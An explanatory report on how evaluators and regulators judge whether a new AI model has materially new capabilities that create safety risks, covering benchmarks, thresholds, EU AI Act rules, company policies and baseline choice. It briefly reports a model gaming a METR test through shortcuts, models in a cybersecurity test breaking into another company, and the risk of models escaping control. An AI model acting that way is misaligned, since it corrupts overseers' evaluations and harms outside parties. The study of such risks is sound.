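# Testing whether a new AI model has materially new capabilities that create new safety risks

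## What is a materially new capability?

A materially new capability is something a new artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that the best existing models cannot, where the difference is large enough to matter to a decision about safety. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators look for such capabilities before a company releases a powerful model. They run the new model and one or more older ones on the same tests to see whether the new one can do anything the others cannot, then consider whether the difference could lead to harm that was not possible before. Much of the difficulty is in judging from test scores whether the new model is more dangerous.

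This report concerns foundation models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as general-purpose technology that takes a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then support many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 among their examples. Less than a year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed size or computing budget for the frontier and lets the boundary move with the tools and permissions a model gets, so the frontier can also shift without further training. Laws and company policies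 define the frontier in their own ways.

Models are usually compared using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several common ones, including LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biology research, and SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Leading systems in early 2026 could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this pattern "jagged". Because results are so uneven across benchmarks, a strong result in one field is weak evidence of ability in another.

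### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when competent people prompt and equip it. A propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For capabilities they use a standard formula from the theory of testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of success always increases with ability, and it is one half when ability equals difficulty.

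A model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model picks the 1% chance and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both choose badly even if both can calculate the averages. The formula for propensities therefore multiplies a rising S-curve by a falling one, so that success is likely within a band of tendencies and less likely on either side. Without the band's upper limit, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

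An evaluator who compares two models has to distinguish a model's ability to answer from its tendency to refuse. If the older model refuses half of the chemistry questions as a precaution and the newer one answers them all, the newer one will score higher even though it may be no better at chemistry.

### A fixed line or another model

Evaluators can judge a model against a fixed capability threshold or against other models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a capability threshold in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as a level at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies set these thresholds in advance, and testers then determine whether a model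 reaches them. For a couple of years, a finding that it did not was much of the case for releasing the model. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a news article from early 2025, the reasoning was that a model that cannot do dangerous things must be safe to release.

A relative assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already examined. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can use this comparison to judge the new model safe in two cases. In the first, the new model is less capable than an older one that the developer judged safe without safeguards. In the second, it is about as capable as an older one that particular safeguards made safe, and the developer will put similar safeguards on the new model.

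Neither route is open to a model that outperforms all earlier models. For such a model, the Frontier Model Forum asks how close it might be to a threshold and how well benchmark results carry over to the real world. A three-point gain on a biology benchmark could matter a great deal if the model is close to the threshold, but it means little if the model is so far below that even a large measurement error wouldn't bring it close. Many developers may also decide in advance that a certain size of gain, or a certain amount of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, however distant the threshold looks.

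That fuller assessment can be a bottleneck test, which checks the model for a specific skill that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon, such as laboratory technique. If the model seems to remove every bottleneck anyone can identify, evaluators can simulate a large part of the threat by having novices attempt a stand-in for the core steps, some with the model and some without it.

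A fixed threshold can include a comparison. The one in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concerns models that significantly enable non-experts "as compared to other baseline resources". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas older safety fields would state the likelihood and severity of harm.

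Thresholds also become less useful as models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Once a model crosses a threshold, or nobody can show that it hasn't, each successor will probably get the same result. Unless there is a higher threshold to test for, evaluators can then only ask how far the new model goes beyond the last one. The weakness of this relative approach is that any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one. If evaluators underestimated the older model's risks, finding that the new one is no worse does not show that it is safe.

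### Three tests in turn

To have a materially new capability that creates a new safety risk, a model must meet three conditions. First, it must do something that the baseline cannot, where the baseline is the models, tools or state of the world the evaluator compares it with. Second, the difference must be material, meaning large enough to change a judgement about risk or a decision about release. Third, the capability must open a path to harm or widen an existing one.

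Suppose a new model can compile a valid crossword on a 25 by 25 grid, while the best earlier models fail on grids larger than 23 by 23. This capability is new but not material, because it won't affect anyone's decision about whether to release the model.

Suppose a model has a context (the amount of text it can work with at one time) ten times longer than any earlier model's, so that a historian can give it all of a parish's registers and ask which families left after a bad harvest. This ability is new and a big enough change to consider before release, but it may create no new risk. The Frontier Model Forum lists longer context and basic computer use as commercially valuable abilities that might need no additional testing, provided that they do not meaningfully expand what an adversary could achieve by existing methods.

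According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Washington think tank CSIS, a new ability is dangerous only if it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger becomes significant when more people can cause the harm, or can cause it faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with better concealment.

Each of a model's abilities has to be judged separately, because the model's overall rank does little to show whether any one of them is materially new. The Frontier Model Forum says that a model with a new kind of input or output that could help with biological laboratory work may deserve a thorough assessment even if it scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

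### Four kinds of novelty

"Something that the baseline cannot do" can mean several things. The simplest is a task that every earlier model failed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives an early example. People could steer OpenAI's GPT-3 by what they wrote in the prompt, an ability that the smaller GPT-2 had shown only faint signs of.

A model can also do an old task far more reliably. A small improvement at each step can make a long job practical for the first time, because every step has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a job of twenty independent steps about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time.

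A capability can also be materially new if a model does an old task far more cheaply or quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs c and works with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. A model that succeeds one time in twenty at $2 an attempt therefore costs $40 per success, while a successor with the same success rate at 10 cents an attempt costs $2. If users can tell a success from a failure, they can keep trying until an attempt works, so the cheaper model can let them do things that were previously too expensive, even though its success rate is the same.

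Finally, a model can combine old abilities into one long piece of work. Earlier models might read an invoice, fill in a spreadsheet and draft a query to a supplier, each on request. A model that closes a firm's monthly accounts unaided needs only these skills and the ability to keep the whole task going. CSIS describes a harmful case that came to light in July 2026, in which OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved from system to system and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Security specialists know each type of step well, but the models carried out a striking amount of the sequence on their own.

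Average benchmark scores can miss some kinds of new capability. They usually rise when a model becomes more reliable, but they reflect a new task only if the benchmark includes it. They don't show what a task costs unless the table reports cost separately. A benchmark of short, separate tasks also doesn't show whether a model can combine its abilities to finish a longer job, and sometimes a benchmark with longer tasks doesn't either. OpenAI notes that a model may finish a multi-step job in a harness (the software around it in a test) that preserves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish the same job in a simpler harness.

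Gains and losses on different questions can also cancel out in an average. For example, a benchmark might have 100 questions, ten of them about planning experiments. The old model gets none of those ten right and 80 of the rest. The new one gets nine of the ten and 71 of the rest. Both score 80. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, and a benchmark total as a noisy sum over unlike ones. Single items are also unreliable, since a model may fail one because the question is ambiguous or the answer was misread.

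A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their average scores no longer separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a count in which nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks showed signs of saturation. To test how much saturated scores miss, the researchers tried to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder tasks, using only those models' correct solutions to tasks that the three best older models had all solved. Because every solution was correct, correctness could not tell the models apart. The best method had an AI judge compare solutions in pairs, and its prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using saturated scores alone.

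So models with equal scores did differ in ability, and the difference left detectable traces. But when the researchers ran the method on earlier periods, judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. This failure is awkward because such a method should catch changes like the arrival of those models.

### Why evaluators compare at all

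One reason for the comparison is that it helps identify which models need slower tests. Automated benchmarks run fairly quickly, but attack exercises by experts and studies of how much a model helps human volunteers need skilled people and far more time. A template policy that METR drafted for developers not yet at the frontier therefore starts with preliminary low-cost evaluations.

Differences are also easier to measure than absolute risk. To estimate a model's total risk, an evaluator would have to know how many people might try to misuse it, what else would stop them and how bad the result would be. The evaluator needs much less of this information to compare two models on the same tasks, with the same scoring and budget. If the test overstates both models' abilities equally, the error cancels out of the difference. This only works while the set-up stays the same, so METR ran models again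 after it enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software.

When a new model closely resembles one that the public has used for a year, evaluators can draw on a record of what people tried and what went wrong. No such record exists for the abilities in which a model exceeds its predecessors, and theory is not an adequate substitute. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* observed in 2021 that small changes of wording can greatly alter a model's performance and that nobody can try every prompt, so it is hard to claim that a model cannot do a given task. Evaluators can still compare a new model with earlier ones to decide which abilities to examine.

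### From scores to risk

To claim that a new model is more dangerous, evaluators must infer greater capability from a difference in scores, and then greater risk from that capability. Either inference can be wrong. Much of GPT-5.4's apparent advance in METR's testing, for example, was in its score and not its capability. OpenAI reports that the raw results implied the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the test, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

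In biology, AI's help with written protocols has not clearly carried over to laboratory work. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work. That trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and models have since advanced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the conditions of its use would allow harm.

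An evaluator may find that a new model scores the same as an older one and conclude that it poses no new risk. In doing so, the evaluator assumes that the benchmark can still distinguish between the models and that the test harness let the new model perform at its best.

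## Which rules and company policies depend on this comparison?

Some current rules let a developer skip part of the testing if its new model is no more capable than an older one. Others impose extra duties on a developer whose model matches or exceeds the best existing models.

An early example is the set of voluntary commitments that seven American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The commitments about particular models covered only generative models that were more powerful overall than the industry frontier, and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore didn't cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4. They included no way of measuring power, so each company had to judge for itself whether a model was covered.

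In August 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. Its first published test, run jointly with its British counterpart, compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version and with models from OpenAI. The test had a baseline and a set of tasks but no cut-off, and the company still decided whether to release the model.

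*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first released in 2023 by the non-profit Partnership on AI, has a category for "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models. A model may belong in it if it significantly advances the state of the art, uses far more parameters or computing power than is standard, can teach itself better than current systems can, or can act directly in the world. Under the guidance, developers of these models should start small, test for risks at each step, have outside experts attack the model, and try it in limited settings before a full release.

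None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. The checklist covers models that meet "at least some" of them, while the online version, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, covers models that meet any of them. The difference matters because one criterion, the ability to act in the world, involves no comparison with other models. If meeting one criterion is enough, any model that can place an order through a website qualifies, even if it is far behind the frontier. The online version also covers major updates, which are compared with the original release. For example, if an update adds video to a text-only model, Partnership on AI encourages the developer to repeat the safety process.

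### The European Union's moving standard

The European Union's AI Act puts the comparison into law. The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and places its heaviest duties on providers of those "with systemic risk". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* describes a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or the large-scale harm they could do. Recital 111 of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. Unlike the White House commitments, the Act therefore covers a model that only matches the most advanced ones.

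Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Any model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or foreseeing that it will. The provider then has to assess and reduce risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

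The capability level required by the definition rises whenever a better model appears, but the computing threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission amends it. A model that matched the frontier in 2025 may be well behind it by 2027 and still exceed the threshold. This worried the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

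A provider whose model is above the threshold can use benchmark results or scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from a model's size and training) to argue that the model does not belong in the class. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the burden of proof is on the provider, and that showing that safeguards keep the risk down isn't enough. The Commission also has wide discretion because its guidelines leave the meaning of "the most advanced models" broad.

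A moving standard keeps the heaviest duties on a small group of companies, but it measures absolute risk poorly. If a model could help someone attack a power grid when it was released, it can still do so after better models come out. Defences may have improved by then, but a comparison of capabilities won't show whether they have.

### Safe reference models in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules for comparing two models. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to comply with the EU AI Act. Appendix 2 lets a signatory do less for a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

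A model can be a safe reference for one risk but not for another. The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For example, a company might use last year's model as its reference for harmful manipulation but have no suitable reference for cyber offence.

An older model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the chapter came out or has gone through the full risk assessment. In the second case, the signatory must have found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, must have received the report. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code treats this condition as met for the signatory's own models. For anyone else's, the signatory needs all the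 information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which in practice rules out most competitors' closed models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for models already on the market is generous because it covers models that never went through the Code's assessment. The chairs' examples of the most advanced models at the time (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) were all already on sale. Such models count as safe baselines partly because there are no known reasons for concern, which is weaker evidence than a completed assessment.

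The new model then has to meet three conditions. The first is that the signatory has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. For instance, a model that can operate laboratory robots might fail this condition even if it has no more biological knowledge than its predecessor.

The next condition is that all the new model's scores on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities must be lower than the reference model's or equal to them "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

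Suppose a company wants to release a small, cheap model and uses its older flagship as the reference for cyber offence. The flagship scores 82 on general reasoning, 70 on coding and 41 on finding software vulnerabilities. The small model scores 76, 69 and 44. Its average is lower (63 against 64.3), but it fails the condition because it scores three points higher on vulnerabilities, unless the company can show that the gain is negligible or makes no material difference to the risk. The Code doesn't give a figure for "negligible", and the company has to supply the statistics to show whether three points is a real difference.

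The last condition covers differences that benchmarks miss. The signatory must not know of any change in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen. If the small model had matched the flagship on every test but had been much more willing to write attack code for strangers, it would have failed this condition.

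Signatories must also build in "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference model. This requirement is in tension with the allowance for negligible error, which lets a new model score slightly higher than the old one and still count as equal. If the tests are noisy, the safety margin could require the new model to score clearly lower. A cautious company would follow the stricter reading, but the appendix doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

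Success brings relief from these duties:

| Stage | What the signatory no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Have independent outside experts evaluate the model for the risk in question |
| After release | Give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Reports to the AI Office | Update the report on the model every six months, provided that it qualifies for every risk identified |
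| Publication | Publish a summary of the report; if all the company's models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either |

The signatory must still identify and analyse the risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria. But most of what it can skip is scrutiny by outsiders, and its own comparison is the basis for skipping it. If the signatory overlooks an ability in that comparison, it can also skip the tests most likely to reveal that ability.

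A newer model can lose this status if its reference model stops counting as safe, for example because someone discovers a dangerous use for it. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or do everything it had skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time, but the signatory must still meet its other duties to keep the model's risks acceptable.

The appendix also does not settle whether a model that qualified through a comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains could add up. If ten successive models each scored half a point above the last, the tenth would score five points above the only model that anyone had fully examined, even though no single gain looked important.

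The Code uses a different baseline for security. A signatory need not meet the commitment to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. The baseline model can come from any company, and the baseline rises each time someone releases a stronger open model.

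### When a modified model becomes a new one

Developers keep changing models after release, so regulators also need to know when a modified model has become a different one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. The study is one of six that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025 to inform work on the AI Act, but its proposals are not the Commission's position.

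Their preferred method starts with a capability profile, which records how difficult a task the model can manage in each of four areas. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists them as, roughly, searching for and attending to information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning abstract concepts, and reasoning with numbers and logic. The distance between the original model's profile (C) and the modified one's (C′) is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

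d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + |C₃ − C′₃| + |C₄ − C′₄|

If a model moves from (4.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0) to (4.0, 4.2, 3.5, 3.6), the distance is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference (0.6 here) because it adds up across updates. Two changes in the same direction, each with a distance of 0.4, put the model 0.8 from where it began. A regulator who always measured from the original model would therefore notice a series of small steps.

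The alternative is to compare the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. A measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement) takes the agreement between the models and removes what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.7. Two unrelated models would then agree on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on the same wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.03, for a total of 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means the models always make the same choice with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

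The two methods can disagree. A modified model might solve the same share of problems at each difficulty level but get different ones right, which would leave its profile unchanged. Or it might answer exactly as before up to a certain difficulty and then do far better on the next level, which could change its profile considerably while hardly changing the overall agreement.

Neither method measures danger. The profile distance treats a loss of ability like a gain of the same size, so a model that has become much worse can count as new. The researchers acknowledge that broad profiles are poor at detecting improvement on a few specific tasks, which is a more serious problem for safety. For example, extra training on one kind of laboratory work might barely change any of the four scores. The researchers also leave the question of whether a model's behavioral tendencies have changed for future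 work.

Because full testing takes time, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether regulators could predict the change from the cost, computing power or data that went into the modification. This is difficult because methods differ in efficiency and adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. They propose experiments such as storing several models' parameters at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and measuring how far each profile shifts. They leave it to policymakers to set cut-offs for these measures.

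In their scheme, better prompts and new tools do not make a new model, because the underlying model is unchanged. The Code of Practice is stricter on this point. If new tools or more computing power during use have materially changed what a model can do, the signatory may have to update its report to the AI Office. The Code's approach makes more sense for safety, because an ability can cause the same harm whether it comes from the model or from the software around it.

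### Thresholds and triggers in company policies

Companies use comparisons mainly to decide which models need expensive tests. In the relative capability assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer uses a set of benchmarks to compare the new model with one it has already evaluated. If the comparison shows that the new model is no riskier than one already judged safe, the developer can usually skip further tests. There is no common numerical cut-off. The developer may begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the early results come close to an area of concern.

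The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to lean towards including too many models in the fuller assessment, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Developers run and score the same benchmark in different ways, so if a company uses a rival's published score as its baseline, any difference in scores may come from the testing set-ups rather than the models.

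METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, sets out a stricter procedure. Its suggested baseline is the frontier of early 2024. The developer fills in a maximum score for each benchmark, and the model must score below every maximum. Some benchmarks cover general ability, including mathematics and programming, and others cover skills closely related to a hazard.

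METR publishes reference scores to help developers choose these limits. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench, another biology test, the average expert scores 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. The limits for hazardous skills should be well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models, so a developer might choose 40% for ProtocolQA and 12% for BioLP-Bench. A model that scored 35% and 14% would then count as over the limit because of its BioLP-Bench score. Any model with special training on chemical or biological data would also count as over the limit, whatever its scores.

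Once a model crosses any of these thresholds, the developer must test it for hazardous capabilities, with as much effort as a malicious user who had the whole model might make. If the developer can't rule out a capability, it must put safeguards in place or stop development and deployment until it can. Even at this stage, METR lets a developer argue that its model lacks a capability by comparing it with another model that has already been through such tests.

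The full evaluation must be repeated at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model that had the full evaluation. Small increases therefore add up. If each new model uses three times the effective compute of its predecessor, the first is below the threshold, but the second uses nine times as much as the last evaluated model and must be evaluated.

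A baseline fixed in early 2024 doesn't rise with the frontier, as the EU's does. As the field advances, more ordinary models will exceed it, and developers far behind the frontier will have to run the full evaluation, which will waste effort on some harmless models. I still expect a fixed baseline to miss fewer dangerous models than a rising one, because a model's ability to do harm doesn't shrink when a competitor releases something better.

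The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used similar triggers. It required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One trigger was a gain on automated tests in areas relevant to risk, equivalent to at least four times the effective compute. The other was six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation (ways of bringing out what a model can do). The first trigger could miss a gain if a test was saturated, but the second did not depend on any score. A model could still gain a dangerous skill from a small amount of well-chosen training without setting off either trigger, if the automated tests missed that skill and six months' worth of improvements had not yet built up.

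Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides which capabilities to track partly by asking whether the harm they could cause would be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools available in 2021. A capability is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. A model can reach High without outperforming any other model, because the baseline is what people could do before such models existed.

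## Which models should form the baseline?

The right baseline depends on the question. A developer that wants to know what its latest round of training achieved can compare the new model with its previous one. A government that wants to know whether the public is about to gain a dangerous ability has to consider what people can already do with any company's model, or with no AI at all. There are six main candidates:

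| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | What did this release change? | A large gain may only bring the developer level with its rivals |
| The best model on public sale | What can customers do now that they couldn't before? | Rivals' safeguards hide part of what their models can do |
| The best open-weight model | What can anyone already do without permission or monitoring? | It may be well behind what paying customers have |
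| The best model known to exist | Has anyone built this ability before? | Outsiders usually can't test unreleased models |
| Unaided humans | Can the model do what only experts can, or what nobody can? | The result depends on which people take the test and how long they get |
| A world without modern AI | How much danger has AI added altogether? | It gets harder to reconstruct every year |

The developer's previous model is the easiest to test, because the developer has its parameters and old test results and can switch off its safeguards. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the most durable baseline. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a company can't take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

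The most capable model may not be publicly available. For example, the Chinese company Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model and published the parameters only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Until then, the public couldn't use the model. An evaluator who asks whether criminals will gain a new ability can leave such a model out of the baseline. Unreleased models matter more if the worry is that a model might escape its developer's control, because that could happen before release.

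Unaided humans and a world without modern AI are different baselines, because people without AI still have search engines, textbooks and colleagues. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of how much a model helps people with weapons or cyberattacks typically compare the model's help with what people could find on the internet. It suggests that other available language models could be a more useful comparison than the web for finding the risk that a particular release adds.

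### The same model against different baselines

Whether DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, looks like an advance depends on the baseline. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) tested 33 models on four benchmarks and combined each model's results into one score, with the average model at 0. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, ahead of the next open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, at 1.11, but behind the overall leader, OpenAI's o3-mini, at 3.11.

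DeepSeek-V3 was a clear advance over other open-weight models. On GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it got 55% right and Qwen2.5-72B got 45%. This gave people a better model to modify or to use without being monitored. But it was ordinary among models sold commercially, four of which had higher combined scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same, at 1.78.

Even the claim that DeepSeek-V3 led the open-weight models depends on how well the tests worked. DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model, R1, scored near the bottom at −2.66 because it repeatedly reached its output limit before answering. An evaluator who treated that score as a measure of R1's ability would have left a strong model out of the baseline and overstated how new DeepSeek-V3's capabilities were.

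### How to identify the most advanced models

Regulators who apply the EU AI Act need a way to tell which models are the most advanced. Hobbhahn and colleagues, writing for the Joint Research Centre's collection of studies on the Act, propose running every candidate on the same few benchmarks, combining each model's results into a single score and comparing it with the score of a chosen reference model.

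Under the proposal, a benchmark qualifies only if researchers and companies generally use it (more than 100 citations is one rough sign) and it measures either general ability or a skill that the other benchmarks don't cover. It must also be public and practical to run. If a run costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days, the regulator should use a smaller sample of the tasks.

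Hobbhahn and colleagues also require that a benchmark not be saturated, meaning that the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. This definition is lenient. The three best scores on HumanEval, a programming test, were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so it counts as unsaturated, although Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it might no longer separate the best models by May 2025. They let the regulator assume a lower maximum score when the answer key contains errors.

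Their suggested set has six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond
- MATH-level-5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval
- 50 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified
- a reduced version of MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering

The trial on 33 models used only the first four, so it included none of the longer tasks that require tool use.

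The researchers combine the scores using principal components analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. Four benchmark scores place each model at a point in a four-dimensional space. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that direction is its score on the first principal component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first in which the cloud is longest, and so on.

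The calculation has three steps. The evaluator first rescales each benchmark by subtracting the average score (m) and dividing by the spread of scores (s), so that a test with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. PCA then gives each benchmark a weight (p). Finally, the evaluator multiplies each rescaled score by its weight and adds up the results:

score = p₁(x₁ − m₁)/s₁ + p₂(x₂ − m₂)/s₂ + p₃(x₃ − m₃)/s₃ + p₄(x₄ − m₄)/s₄

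Here x₁ to x₄ are the new model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as decimals. The averages, spreads and weights stay the same from one new model to the next, so the formula for the trial data simplifies to:

score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests. That gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 without rounding. Any developer can calculate its own model's score the same way.

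The four benchmarks had nearly equal influence (between 23% and 26% each), and the researchers expect that a plain average would rank the models in much the same order. They offer a simpler version of the method that is close to a plain average. PCA is more useful when benchmarks have different scales or overlap heavily. It also shows how much of the variation between models a single score leaves out. In this trial, the first component accounted for 69% of that variation, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. For example, a model that gained 20 points on GPQA-diamond and lost 28 on MATH-level-5 would have almost the same combined score.

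### Where to draw the line

The cut-off is the score of a model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration, which sets the cut-off at 0.99, and nine of the 33 models score at least that much. They say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice. The trial includes neither, but it does include o1-preview, which scored 2.79. If the regulator used that score as the cut-off, only o1-preview and o3-mini would qualify.

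PCA therefore ranks the models but can't determine how many count as "the most advanced". Hobbhahn and colleagues treat that as a decision about law, policy and risk, and leave it to the regulator. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, so a model could drop out of the group without changing.

Screening out weak models early would save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively, and only the models that remained would take the expensive tests with tools. These percentages are illustrative. However, the first stage would exclude a model with poor general knowledge but one outstanding skill.

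A company might also deliberately make its model score badly to escape regulation. The researchers would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and if the regulator got a much better result than the company using the same method, the regulator's result would stand. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would see them, but that wouldn't deter a company from deliberately scoring badly on a test that customers ignore.

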